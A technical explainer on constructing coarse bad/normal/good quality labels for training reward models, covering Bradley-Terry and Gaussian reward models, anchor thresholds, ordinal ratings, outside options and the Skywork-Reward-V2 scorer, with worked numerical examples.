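# Building Coarse Response-Quality Labels for Reward Models from Reward-Model Scores and from LLM or Human Judges

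## What coarse quality labels are and why preference data lack them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for the quality of the response. Developers use reward models to train large language models (LLMs) and to select among their outputs. The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on prompts paired with good responses. They then train a reward model on human preferences between responses. In the last stage, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. To select among outputs, a system can generate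 several responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or a developer can score a large collection of responses to many prompts and keep only the top part as training data.

Most of the human judgments used to train reward models come as preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one an annotator preferred. It does not show whether either response is good in itself. A coarse quality label does, by classifying a single response as bad, normal or good. Annotators can assign these labels by hand, or developers can compute them from the scores of an existing reward model or an LLM prompted to act as a judge.

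### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of responses A and B to the same prompt. The model gives the probability that an annotator prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, 0.05 when it is higher by 3, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. To lower the loss, each training step raises the reward of the preferred response and lowers that of the other.

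The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant c to both has no effect, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). For example, rewards for A and B of 2 and 1, 102 and 101, or −8 and −9 all give a probability of 0.73 that A is preferred, and the same loss.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and gets two correct explanations, one a little clearer than the other. Another user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and one response gives 1987 while the other gives 1961 with some invented detail. Annotators prefer the clearer explanation and the 1987 answer. Each record shows only which response was preferred, so a reward model that gives 2 and 1 to both pairs fits them exactly as well as one that gives 2 and 1 to the good pair and −8 and −9 to the bad pair.

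As the example suggests, the constant can differ between prompts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the proposition that shifting all rewards for a prompt by an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. A response with reward 4 on one prompt therefore need not be better than a response with reward 2 on another, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*. Dorka adds that plain win-or-lose records give a good response that narrowly loses to an even better one the same label as a very bad response, so training can penalise both in the same way.

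Winning a comparison is also weaker evidence of quality than it may seem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns that in safety-critical fields such as medicine, a response can win because it is clear, confident or well structured, even though it is less accurate or less safe than the other response. This problem is separate from the missing constant, because the ranking itself may be wrong about accuracy or safety, which matter most in these fields.

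### When the missing level matters

The unknown constant does not affect a choice among responses to one prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally. It matters when a decision pools responses to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each. They scored all the responses with six open reward models and kept the top 30 percent of the pool. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other responses they had generated for the same prompt. The subtraction preserved every within-prompt ranking but replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses, and the average helpfulness of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

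Three of the six models were trained on preference pairs, and their selections also got worse, by 0.15 to 0.33 points, when the offsets between prompts were removed. If those offsets had been pure noise, removing them should not have hurt. Reward models trained on comparisons therefore learn some information about the absolute quality of responses, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not require it.

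Supervising the level directly helps further. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched versions of small reward models. One version learned both the differences between ratings within each prompt and the prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only version was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3 percent. But the responses it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.118 points lower. Choosing between the two by accuracy on pairs, the usual test of a reward model, would therefore have meant picking the worse one for selecting responses across prompts.

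### Finer comparisons are still comparisons

Many datasets record more than a single win or loss. When several people judge the same pair, a developer can keep the soft preference label, which is the share of annotators who preferred the first response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, count a tie as half a vote for each side. With three votes for A, one for B and one tie, the soft label is 3.5 out of 5, or 0.7. The Bradley–Terry model fits this label with a reward gap of about 0.85, whereas a majority vote would turn it into a win for A, and training would keep widening the gap. The soft label preserves the disagreement but determines only the gap between the two rewards, so a label near 0.5 is compatible with two excellent responses, two useless ones, or two responses that divide opinion.

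Annotators can also grade the strength of a preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). "Much better" can describe the distance from mediocre to excellent or from dreadful to mediocre. One option did concern absolute quality: annotators could choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The researchers excluded those votes. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), excluded every pair that had received even one such vote. This is sensible when training on comparisons, but it discards the one piece of evidence that both responses were bad.

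### Which datasets rate single responses

Some datasets contain the missing information because their makers asked for a rating of each response. An early large example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which collected four responses to each of 63,967 instructions from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For one of its reward models, the paper averaged each response's four scores into a single number. Ratings like these can be turned into preference pairs by making the higher-scoring response the winner, but the pair no longer shows whether the scores were 5 and 4 or 2 and 1.

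*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) released 37,000 samples with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 kept the five attributes and raised the number of annotators per response from one to at least three. HelpSteer2-Preference later added comparisons gathered in the same annotation project. HelpSteer2 therefore has both ratings and comparisons, and a developer can start from the human ratings to build coarse quality labels for it. HelpSteer3-Preference and MultiPref, both from 2025, are more typical of recent datasets, which give a reward model comparisons to learn from.

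| Dataset | Who judged | What the judges recorded |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | A score from 1 to 5 on four aspects for each of 255,864 responses |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | People | A rating from 0 to 4 on five attributes for each of 21,362 responses, and comparisons of the two responses to a prompt |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | People, including specialists in science, code and languages | A comparison from −3 to 3 with a short justification, for 40,476 pairs |
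| MultiPref (2025) | Ordinary and expert annotators | Which of two responses was clearly or slightly better, or a tie |

Comparisons capture differences that ratings miss. Wang and colleagues matched HelpSteer2 comparisons to the ratings and found that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to separate such responses, and a three-class label is coarser still. Coarse quality labels can still be useful alongside comparisons because they show roughly where on the scale the two responses lie, while a comparison shows only which is better.

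### The label as two yes/no answers

The three classes are easier to use in training when written as two yes-or-no questions about a response. The first is whether its quality, on a numerical scale, reaches a lower threshold τ1, and the second is whether it reaches an upper threshold τ2. The answers, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no, are the anchor labels. A bad response has the labels (0, 0), a normal one (1, 0) and a good one (1, 1). The combination (0, 1) cannot occur, because any response that reaches τ2 also reaches τ1.

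Anchor labels make the loss sensitive to a constant added to every reward, which preference pairs cannot detect. For example, suppose τ1 is −1, τ2 is 1, and a response labeled normal has reward 0. If the reward model adds 5 to every reward, its predictions for pairs stay the same, but this response now has reward 5, far above τ2. This contradicts the label, so the loss rises. The labels are called anchors because the thresholds hold the reward scale in place.

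### From a score to a label in five steps

Where no one has rated the responses, Fang and colleagues produce the labels automatically. Their recipe has five steps:

1. Score every response in the training data. The scorer is either an external reward model, which gives one number, or a judge, which rates several dimensions of quality separately.
2. If there are several dimensions, aggregate their scores into one number by a weighted sum. An external reward model's score skips this step.
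3. Centre the scores by subtracting the average over the training set.
4. Cut the centred scores at two quantiles to obtain τ1 and τ2. Fang and colleagues use the 25th and 75th percentiles.
5. Label each response bad if its score is below τ1, good if it is at or above τ2, and normal if it falls between them.

An LLM judge might rate the clearer explanation of the blue sky from the example above on the six dimensions that Fang and colleagues chose, each from 1 to 10. Suppose it gives 9 for instruction-following, 6 for factual correctness, 7 for completeness, 8 for clarity, 8 for conciseness and 10 for safety. The weights are 0.25 for each of the first two dimensions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.10 for each of the other three, so the aggregate score is 2.25 + 1.50 + 1.40 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 1.00 = 7.75. If the average over the training set is 7.40, the centred score is 0.35. If the two percentiles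 of the centred scores used as thresholds are −0.90 and 0.85, the response scores above the lower threshold but below the upper one, so its anchor labels are (1, 0) and its class is normal.

An external reward model would have replaced the six ratings with a single number on its own scale, such as 11.2, and the response would have gone straight to centring. Fang and colleagues ran the recipe both ways, using one external reward model from the Skywork series and two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They did so even for HelpSteer2, which already had human ratings.

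### Two papers that train on such labels

Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), note that Bradley–Terry scores are only relative, which makes it hard in practice to set a threshold above which a response is acceptable. Their reward model instead spreads probability over the ratings 1 to 9. A coarse quality label indicates which part of that range the model should favour: 1 to 3 for bad, 4 to 6 for normal and 7 to 9 for good. Preference data that record only the winner do not distinguish between the six kinds of pair that labels on both responses would separate: good over normal, good over bad, normal over bad, both good, both normal and both bad.

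Chen and colleagues made their labels with a method similar to the five-step recipe. For general data, GPT-4o scored each response on several dimensions, and they averaged the scores and assigned classes by fixed score intervals. They then checked mathematics and coding answers against known solutions and relabeled wrong ones as bad. They also removed pairs whose labels contradicted the recorded preference, such as a normal response preferred over a good one. These pairs made up less than 0.1 percent of the data. For role-play dialogues, six human experts assigned the classes directly, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed.

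Fang and colleagues describe that work as the closest to their own, but they use the labels differently. They train a Gaussian reward model, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the quality of each response. Comparisons alone cannot determine the level or the scale of those two numbers, but two anchor labels per response are enough to determine both.

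## How a reward model learns from the labels

Fang et al. and Chen et al. build coarse quality labels into the loss in different ways, but both also train on preference pairs, which supply the finer ordering of responses.

### A mean and a spread for each response

A Bradley–Terry model gives each response one number, while a Gaussian reward model gives it two, a mean r and a standard deviation s. The Gaussian model treats the response's quality as normally distributed, on a bell curve centred at r with its width set by s. A correct date might have a small s, because nearly everyone would judge it alike, while a risky joke might have the same r and a much larger s. The idea goes back to a 1927 paper on comparisons by the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

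Fang and colleagues build the model from an LLM. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with two small output layers, which take the LLM's internal representation of the prompt and response as input. One layer computes r, and the other computes s² using a function that keeps s² above zero.

To predict a comparison, the model in effect draws a quality for each response and checks which is higher. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, with mean r(A) − r(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)². The probability that an annotator prefers A is therefore

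P(A over B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.76. If both standard deviations are 3, the same gap gives only 0.59. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a nearly even vote only as a small gap in reward. A Gaussian model can also represent it as a larger gap between two responses on which opinions vary widely.

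### What comparisons leave open

The extra number makes the problem of the missing level worse. Fang and colleagues prove that two changes to a Gaussian reward model leave every preference probability as it was. One is to add a constant to every r, which cancels in the difference, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. The other is to multiply every r and every s by the same positive number, which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. All three models below predict the same votes:

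| Model | r(A) and r(B) | s(A) and s(B) | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 added to each r | 101 and 100 | 1 and 1 | 0.76 |
| Each r and s multiplied by 10 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 0.76 |

Comparisons determine the scale of a Bradley–Terry model's rewards, because the model's noise has a fixed size and multiplying the rewards by 10 would change its predictions. Only the zero point is left undetermined. In a Gaussian model the scale is undetermined too, and like the zero point it can differ between prompts, so an s of 2 on one prompt need not indicate more disagreement than an s of 1 on another.

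### Recovering r and s from two probabilities

Two thresholds on the quality scale remove this freedom. Let p1 be the probability that a response's quality reaches the lower threshold τ1, and p2 the probability that it reaches the upper threshold τ2. Under the Gaussian model,

p1 = Φ((r − τ1) / s) and p2 = Φ((r − τ2) / s).

Write z1 for the number at which Φ equals p1, and z2 for the number at which Φ equals p2. Both can be looked up in a table of the normal distribution. The two equations become

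r − τ1 = s × z1 and r − τ2 = s × z2.

Subtracting the second from the first eliminates r and leaves τ2 − τ1 = s × (z1 − z2). It follows that

s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s × z1.

A response is always more likely to reach the lower threshold than the higher one, so z1 is greater than z2 and s is positive.

Suppose τ1 = −1, τ2 = 1, p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.3. Then z1 ≈ 1.28 and z2 ≈ −0.52, so the spread is s ≈ 2 / 1.81 ≈ 1.11 and the mean is r ≈ −1 + 1.11 × 1.28 ≈ 0.42. If p2 were 0.1 instead, r would be 0 and s would be about 0.78. With p1 = 0.6 and p2 = 0.4, r would also be 0, but s would be about 3.95, because the two probabilities have the same average but are closer together.

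One threshold would not be enough to fix the scale of r and s, even together with comparisons. A model could multiply every r's distance from the threshold and every s by the same factor without changing the preference probabilities or the probability of reaching that threshold. A second threshold at a fixed distance from the first rules this out, because the rescaled model would give the wrong probability of reaching the second threshold.

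The thresholds also set the units of the trained model's r and s. Because the thresholds come from the scorer's centred scores, r and s are in the scorer's units. If a developer doubled both thresholds but kept the same labels, the r and s that fit the labels would double too.

### The joint loss

The training data contain classes rather than probabilities, so the model predicts a probability for each class: 1 − p1 for bad, p1 − p2 for normal and p2 for good. The anchor loss for a response is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response's recorded class. In the example with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.3, the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The loss is 2.30 if the label is bad, 0.51 if normal and 1.20 if good.

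The preference loss works on pairs. If y is the soft preference label and P is the model's probability that A wins, the loss for the pair is −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]. Training minimises the sum

joint loss = average preference loss + λ × average anchor loss,

where λ sets the weight of the labels. Fang and colleagues used λ = 0.1 on their real datasets. Even a small weight can fix the level and the unit, because the preference loss does not resist a shift or a common rescaling. The responses with anchor labels also need not be the ones that appear in the preference pairs, so a developer can label only part of a dataset.

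### What the convergence theorem states

Fang and colleagues also prove that the method recovers the true r and s as the data grow. Their theorem gives an upper limit that, with high probability, holds for the average error of both estimates. One part of the limit reflects how well the chosen family of functions can approximate the true ones. The other part reflects chance variation in the data and depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so a million preference pairs cannot make up for having only a few hundred anchor labels. This part of the proof uses the anchor loss alone to determine r and s, and requires only that the preference loss not make the estimates worse.

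The theorem assumes that the true r and s vary smoothly with the representation of the response and that this representation stays fixed during training. In the experiments, however, training changes the LLM that produces the representation. The rate at which the error limit falls with more data also depends heavily on the number of dimensions in the representation. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that Fang and colleagues trained, represents a response with 3,072 numbers. For functions with a smoothness index of 2, the theorem's rate implies that ten times as much data would reduce the error limit by only about 0.15 percent. The theorem is good evidence that two thresholds are enough in principle, but it is little help in estimating how accurate r and s are in a trained model.

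### When the scorer always gives the same label

Another assumption concerns the labels. Fang and colleagues do not raise the following objection, which is inferred from their equations and labelling procedure.

Deriving r and s requires the probability that a response reaches each threshold. The theory obtains it by treating each label as a random draw. The response's quality comes out a little higher or lower each time, and the label records which thresholds that draw reached. The proof also requires every class to have some minimum probability for every response. The real labels, however, come from one fixed score. An external reward model returns the same number each time it scores the same response, and Fang and colleagues set the temperature of their LLM judges, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0. A response that scores above τ1 once will do so practically every time,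 so the true p1 and p2 for these labels are 0 or 1.

The formulas then fail. For a normal response, p1 is 1 and p2 is 0, so z1 is infinite, z2 is minus infinity and s comes out as 0, while r could be anywhere between the thresholds. For a good response, both probabilities are 1, and the formula for s subtracts infinity from infinity. The loss has the same problem, because a model that could predict the class of every response perfectly would keep lowering its loss by shrinking s towards zero. For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, a normal response with r = 0 has an anchor loss of 0.38 if s is 1, 0.05 if s is 0.5 and less than 0.0001 if s is 0.25.

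*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) proves a closely related result for a model that learns its thresholds from graded comparisons. If a set of rewards and thresholds puts every training example in the right category, multiplying them all by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The paper adds a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this. The Gaussian model's thresholds are fixed, but its noise can shrink, which has the same effect as growing the thresholds in this model, where the noise has a fixed size.

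In practice s does not have to collapse, because the model cannot predict the scorer's classes perfectly. Suppose 100 responses look alike to the model, and the scorer labeled 10 of them bad, 60 normal and 30 good. The best single prediction for all of them is p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.3, which gives r = 0.42 and s = 1.11, as in the worked example. Here, though, s measures how much the scorer's scores vary among responses that the model cannot tell apart. A larger model that could tell them apart would learn a smaller s, even if people disagreed about the responses just as much.

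The preference votes carry limited information about human disagreement. They can show that s is large compared with the gap between two responses, but they cannot determine its absolute size, because multiplying r and s by the same number does not change the predicted votes. The absolute size has to come from the labels, and labels from a fixed scorer do not record how much people's opinions of a single response vary. The learned s is therefore best read as a mixture of disagreement between annotators and uncertainty about the score the scorer will give. It can still be useful, for instance to mark down responses whose score is hard to predict.

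The experiments of Fang and colleagues do not show whether the method works when a fixed scorer supplies the labels. In a simulation where they knew the true r and s, the model with two anchor labels recovered both, while models trained only on preferences did not. But the simulation drew a random quality for each response before labelling it, so it satisfied the assumption that a fixed scorer violates. They also randomly changed the class of up to 40 percent of responses, and the method still outperformed a Gaussian model without anchors. These random errors add variation to the labels, so the test does not reproduce the problem with a fixed scorer, which is a lack of variation.

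On real data, they found that r and s were strongly correlated in a Gaussian model trained without anchor labels and less correlated in models trained with them. They conclude that the labels separate quality from uncertainty about preferences, but the weaker correlation shows only that s is no longer largely a copy of r. To show that s measures disagreement, they would have to compare it with how much several people's ratings of the same response vary. HelpSteer2 contains such ratings.

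A developer could also supply the missing variation by collecting several ratings of each response. If ten people, or ten different judges, rate a response and nine of the ratings reach τ1 while three reach τ2, then 0.9 and 0.3 are estimates of p1 and p2. PersonalLLM, one of the four datasets that Fang and colleagues used, already has scores from ten reward models for every response. They turned those scores into votes between pairs, but a developer could also put the scores on a common scale and calculate the share that reach each threshold. The resulting s would measure disagreement among reward models, which may differ from disagreement among people.

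### Probabilities over the ratings 1 to 9

For their ordinal probabilistic reward model, Chen and colleagues prompt an LLM to score a response from 1 to 9 and take the probability it gives each of the nine digits as the next token. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, and the reward is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. A response with probability 0.5 on 7 and 0.5 on 8 therefore has a reward of 7.5. The method doesn't require recovering a mean and a standard deviation or adding a new output layer. The scale stops at 9 because common LLMs split larger numbers into several tokens.

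For a preference pair, the model calculates the probability that response A wins over response B by treating their ratings as independent draws and adding up the probability of every combination in which A's rating is higher. Suppose A's rating is 8 or 6, with probability 0.5 each, and B's is 7 or 4, also with probability 0.5 each. A rating of 8 is higher than both of B's possible ratings, and a rating of 6 is higher than only the 4, so the probability that A wins is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Equal ratings count as a win for neither response.

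Training on pairs raises this probability for the preferred response. If the model moves a small amount of A's probability up one rating, say from 7 to 8, A's chance of winning rises by that amount times B's probability on 7. This product is never negative, so training pushes the preferred response up the scale and the other response down.

Even when ratings are limited to 1 through 9, the probability that A beats B does not determine how good either response is. A wins with probability 1 if A is certain to get 9 and B is certain to get 8, but also if A is certain to get 2 and B is certain to get 1. The coarse quality labels distinguish between these cases because each class covers its own range of three ratings.

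### Region flooding

The simplest way to use the labels is to count only the combinations in which both ratings fall in the regions that match their labels. If the preferred response A is labelled good and B is labelled normal, there are nine such combinations, with A at 7, 8 or 9 and B at 4, 5 or 6. A's rating is higher in all nine, so none has to be excluded, and the quantity to maximise is the probability that A falls in the good region times the probability that B falls in the normal region. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.56.

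This flattens the gradient inside each region. The result is 0.56 whether all of A's 0.8 lies on 7 or all of it lies on 9, so training does not push it towards either rating. The model learns the class of each response but is no longer trained to separate responses further, even though the reward also depends on the position within a region. This problem does not arise when both responses are from the same class. If both are good, A wins only with 8 over 7, 9 over 7 or 9 over 8, so the exact ratings still matter.

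Chen and colleagues restore the pressure with region flooding, which enlarges the square into a triangle of combinations in which A's rating is higher than B's. In the example, the smallest such triangle that contains the square covers the ratings 4 to 9 for both responses and has 15 combinations instead of 9. If the model still gives B a probability of 0.1 on the rating 7, moving 0.2 of A's probability from 7 to 8 would leave the square's total unchanged. It raises the triangle's total by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, because the triangle includes the combination of 8 for A and 7 for B.

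The enlargement also loosens the constraint. The triangle includes ratings of 5 for A and 4 for B, even though A is labelled good. The labels therefore guide the ratings towards the right regions without forcing them there. The gradient appears to justify the looser constraint, since results on a benchmark of verifiable answers fell by 1.0 to 2.9 percent when Chen and colleagues removed the flooding step.

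Pairs without quality labels can go into the same training run. For these pairs, the model counts all 36 combinations of ratings in which the preferred response has the higher rating. Chen and colleagues also propose a version for uncertain labels, in which a response that might be good or normal gets a region that covers both classes.

Fixed labels do less damage here than in the Gaussian model, because the method uses each class as a target region and does not infer a spread from how often the class occurs. The spread of the nine probabilities still needs cautious interpretation. Chen and colleagues present it as a measure of the model's confidence and a way to represent disagreement between annotators, but their training data record only one winner per pair, and the loss pushes the winner towards 9 and the loser towards 1 even if the vote was close. Disagreement can affect the learned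 distribution only when the records for similar responses conflict.

### An outside option

Annotators can also supply an absolute level while they compare responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option to each comparison, so that an annotator can reject all the responses. They set the reward of rejecting everything to 0. For two responses, the probability of choosing A is

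P(A) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

and the 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option. With R(A) = 1 and R(B) = −0.5, the annotator chooses A with probability 0.63, chooses B with probability 0.14 and rejects both with probability 0.23. Adding a constant to both rewards would change the last of these, so the data fix the zero point. A positive reward means that an annotator would choose the response over rejecting it more often than not.

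Rho and Lee use a reward of 0 to mark what is just acceptable for a given prompt, whereas Fang and colleagues apply the same thresholds, τ1 and τ2, to the scores of all prompts. Rho and Lee assume that people's standards depend on the prompt and are likely to be stricter for a factual question than for a creative task. Two responses with the same reward can therefore differ in quality if they answer different prompts. The outside option suits a system that has to decide whether to show a response at all, while common thresholds are better for choosing the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts.

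The zero point also depends on how developers sample the data. Suppose annotators reject both responses in 20 percent of cases and choose each response in 40 percent. If a developer rebalances the data so that rejections make up 40 percent and each response 30 percent, every learned reward falls by about 0.98, according to Rho and Lee's bias formula. A response with a true reward of 0.5 would then appear unacceptable.

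Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews with simulated annotators. A small language model wrote continuations, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. Rejecting both continuations had a score of 0, and the simulated annotator chose the option with the highest score after random noise was added. On 1,000 test prompts, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable texts with one attempt per prompt and 210 when the system chose the best of 32, because more attempts give the system more chances to pick a bad text that the reward model overrates. A stricter threshold, which rises with the number of attempts, reduced the number to 63. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a usable zero point from such choices, but it doesn't show whether human annotators would apply the option "none is acceptable" consistently. The "Neither response is valid" votes in HelpSteer2-Preference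 could be used to check this.

### Graded comparisons

Judgments such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" give a reward model more information than a record of which response won, but they still don't show how good either response is on its own. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn each grade into a soft preference label. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer the response, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.10 in the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that finer grades make a reward model less prone to fit noise in a limited dataset, if annotators' grades match the views of the population on average.

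In other methods, developers set the size of the gap by hand. The developers of Llama 2 tried requiring a margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", but had no principled way to pick these numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn cut points on the reward difference, so that a small positive difference predicts "slightly better" and a larger one predicts "better". On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, their model predicted the recorded grade to within one step in 72.5 percent of cases. The best result was 48.7 percent when they fitted cut points to ordinary reward models after training. Differences in reward can thus have a definite meaning without labels for single responses, but a developer who needs the level still has to collect quality labels or offer an outside option.

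## Scoring responses with an external reward model

An external reward model is the simplest automatic source of quality labels. A developer gives a ready-made reward model each prompt with one response and records the score it returns. The developer does not have to choose dimensions, weights or judging instructions. The scores have no fixed range, so a score of 11.2 or −4 can be interpreted only by comparison with other scores from the same model.

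Fang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) point out in *PersonalLLM* that many reward models return different scores for the same text when the batch size changes. They scored one response at a time and checked that the scores were reproducible. Without these precautions, a response close to a threshold could change class between two runs.

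### The data behind Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked in two stages, collecting 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Human annotators checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and run the code for programming tasks. LLMs labelled others. The researchers trained a reward model on the LLM-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved fewer for pairs it got right, depending on its confidence. LLMs then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt.

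The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. It relied mainly on two reward models, the best one from the first stage and one trained only on human-checked pairs. It kept a pair if the recorded winner agreed with the model trained on human-checked pairs and with either the other reward model or the LLM judges.

In a test on the first round, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by LLMs alone raised it by 0.1. Still, over 99 percent of the 40 million pairs in the final training set contain prompts or responses written by LLMs.

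The scorer's training data limits the conclusions its scores can support. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they could not tell which response was better, but Fang and colleagues apply the scorer to datasets they chose because annotators disagree. Information seeking and coding also make up 73 percent of the training prompts, while creative writing makes up 4.1 percent and role play 0.4 percent, so the scorer was trained on far fewer examples of the tasks where taste matters most.

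Liu and colleagues also considered having annotators score responses individually, which earlier work had found more effective than comparing them. They decided against it because they could not realistically hold human and LLM annotators to a shared standard. Applying a common threshold to the finished model's scores also requires a shared standard.

### Accuracy and cost

The series has eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Liu and colleagues tested them on seven benchmarks, which mostly measure how often a model gives the better response the higher score. The table shows results in percent for three of the benchmarks, along with the average of all seven. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, PPE Preference uses votes by members of the public, and JudgeBench tests correctness on hard problems.

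| Scorer | RewardBench | PPE Preference | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B (used by Fang and colleagues) | 93.0 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B, the best earlier open reward model | 95.1 | 64.2 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 67.7 | 59.8 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 84.2 | 67.3 | 64.8 | 70.8 |

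The 3B model was a strong scorer for its size in 2025, but the two LLM judges in the table date from 2024. o3-mini, a reasoning model, had already reached 86.2 percent on JudgeBench at its highest setting. The comparison therefore does not show that a small reward model would outperform a current LLM judge.

The clearest advantage of scoring with an external reward model is its low cost. A reward model reads the prompt and response once and returns a number. An LLM judge is usually a far larger model, and it must also read instructions and generate its ratings token by token. For budget planning, Liu and colleagues assume prices of 1 cent per pair for filtering that relies mainly on reward models, 5 cents for a label from LLMs guided by human examples, and 50 cents for a human label. They give no measured comparison. At those prices, the roughly 9,000 HelpSteer2 pairs that Fang and colleagues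 used would cost $90, $450 and $4,500 respectively. The 1-cent figure includes some LLM labelling, so a run with only a reward model should cost less.

### Why one cut can sort prompts

An external reward model trained on preference pairs is not trained to get the level of its scores right, which is the same problem the labels are meant to fix. The recipe still takes the level from this model and applies one pair of thresholds to all prompts.

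A simplified model shows where that level comes from. Suppose the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = w · ψ, where ψ is the list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. For a pair in which A won, a training step changes the weights w in proportion to

(1 − P) × (ψ(A) − ψ(B)),

where P is the probability the model gave to A's win. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its being about cookery, has the same value for A and B. The difference is zero, so the weight of that feature stays at its starting value. A feature that differs between responses, such as a factual error, does get a trained weight, which the model then applies on every prompt. The score is thus a mixture of a trained part, which can be comparable across prompts, and an arbitrary offset for each prompt. In a real reward model the features do not separate so neatly, and training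 also changes the LLM that computes them, but the same two influences are present.

The damage from the offsets depends on their size. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 between the average scores of different prompts and 1 between responses to the same prompt. Cuts at the 25th and 75th percentiles then lie 2.13 points below and above the overall average. In this case the label depends mostly on the prompt. On a prompt whose average is 3 points above the overall average, 81 percent of responses are labeled good. On a prompt 3 points below, 81 percent are labeled bad, and on a prompt at the overall average, 97 percent are labeled normal. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the label depends mostly on the response, since 35 percent of responses are labeled good on a prompt one standard deviation above the average and 15 percent on a prompt one below.

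A developer can measure how much scores vary within and between prompts before cutting them into coarse labels. If each prompt has two responses with scores a and b, the average of (a − b)² / 2 over all prompts estimates the variance within prompts. The rest of the total variance is between prompts.

In Fang and colleagues' method, the new reward model will tend to copy the offsets. If a prompt's offset causes both of its responses to be labeled "bad", the anchor loss pushes both rewards down and the preference loss does not push them back up.

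### Real differences between prompts

A large spread in scores between prompts may reflect real differences in response quality. LLMs answer some questions well almost every time and fail at others, so even perfectly accurate labels would be unevenly distributed over prompts. However, it is hard to tell these differences from arbitrary offsets in the scores.

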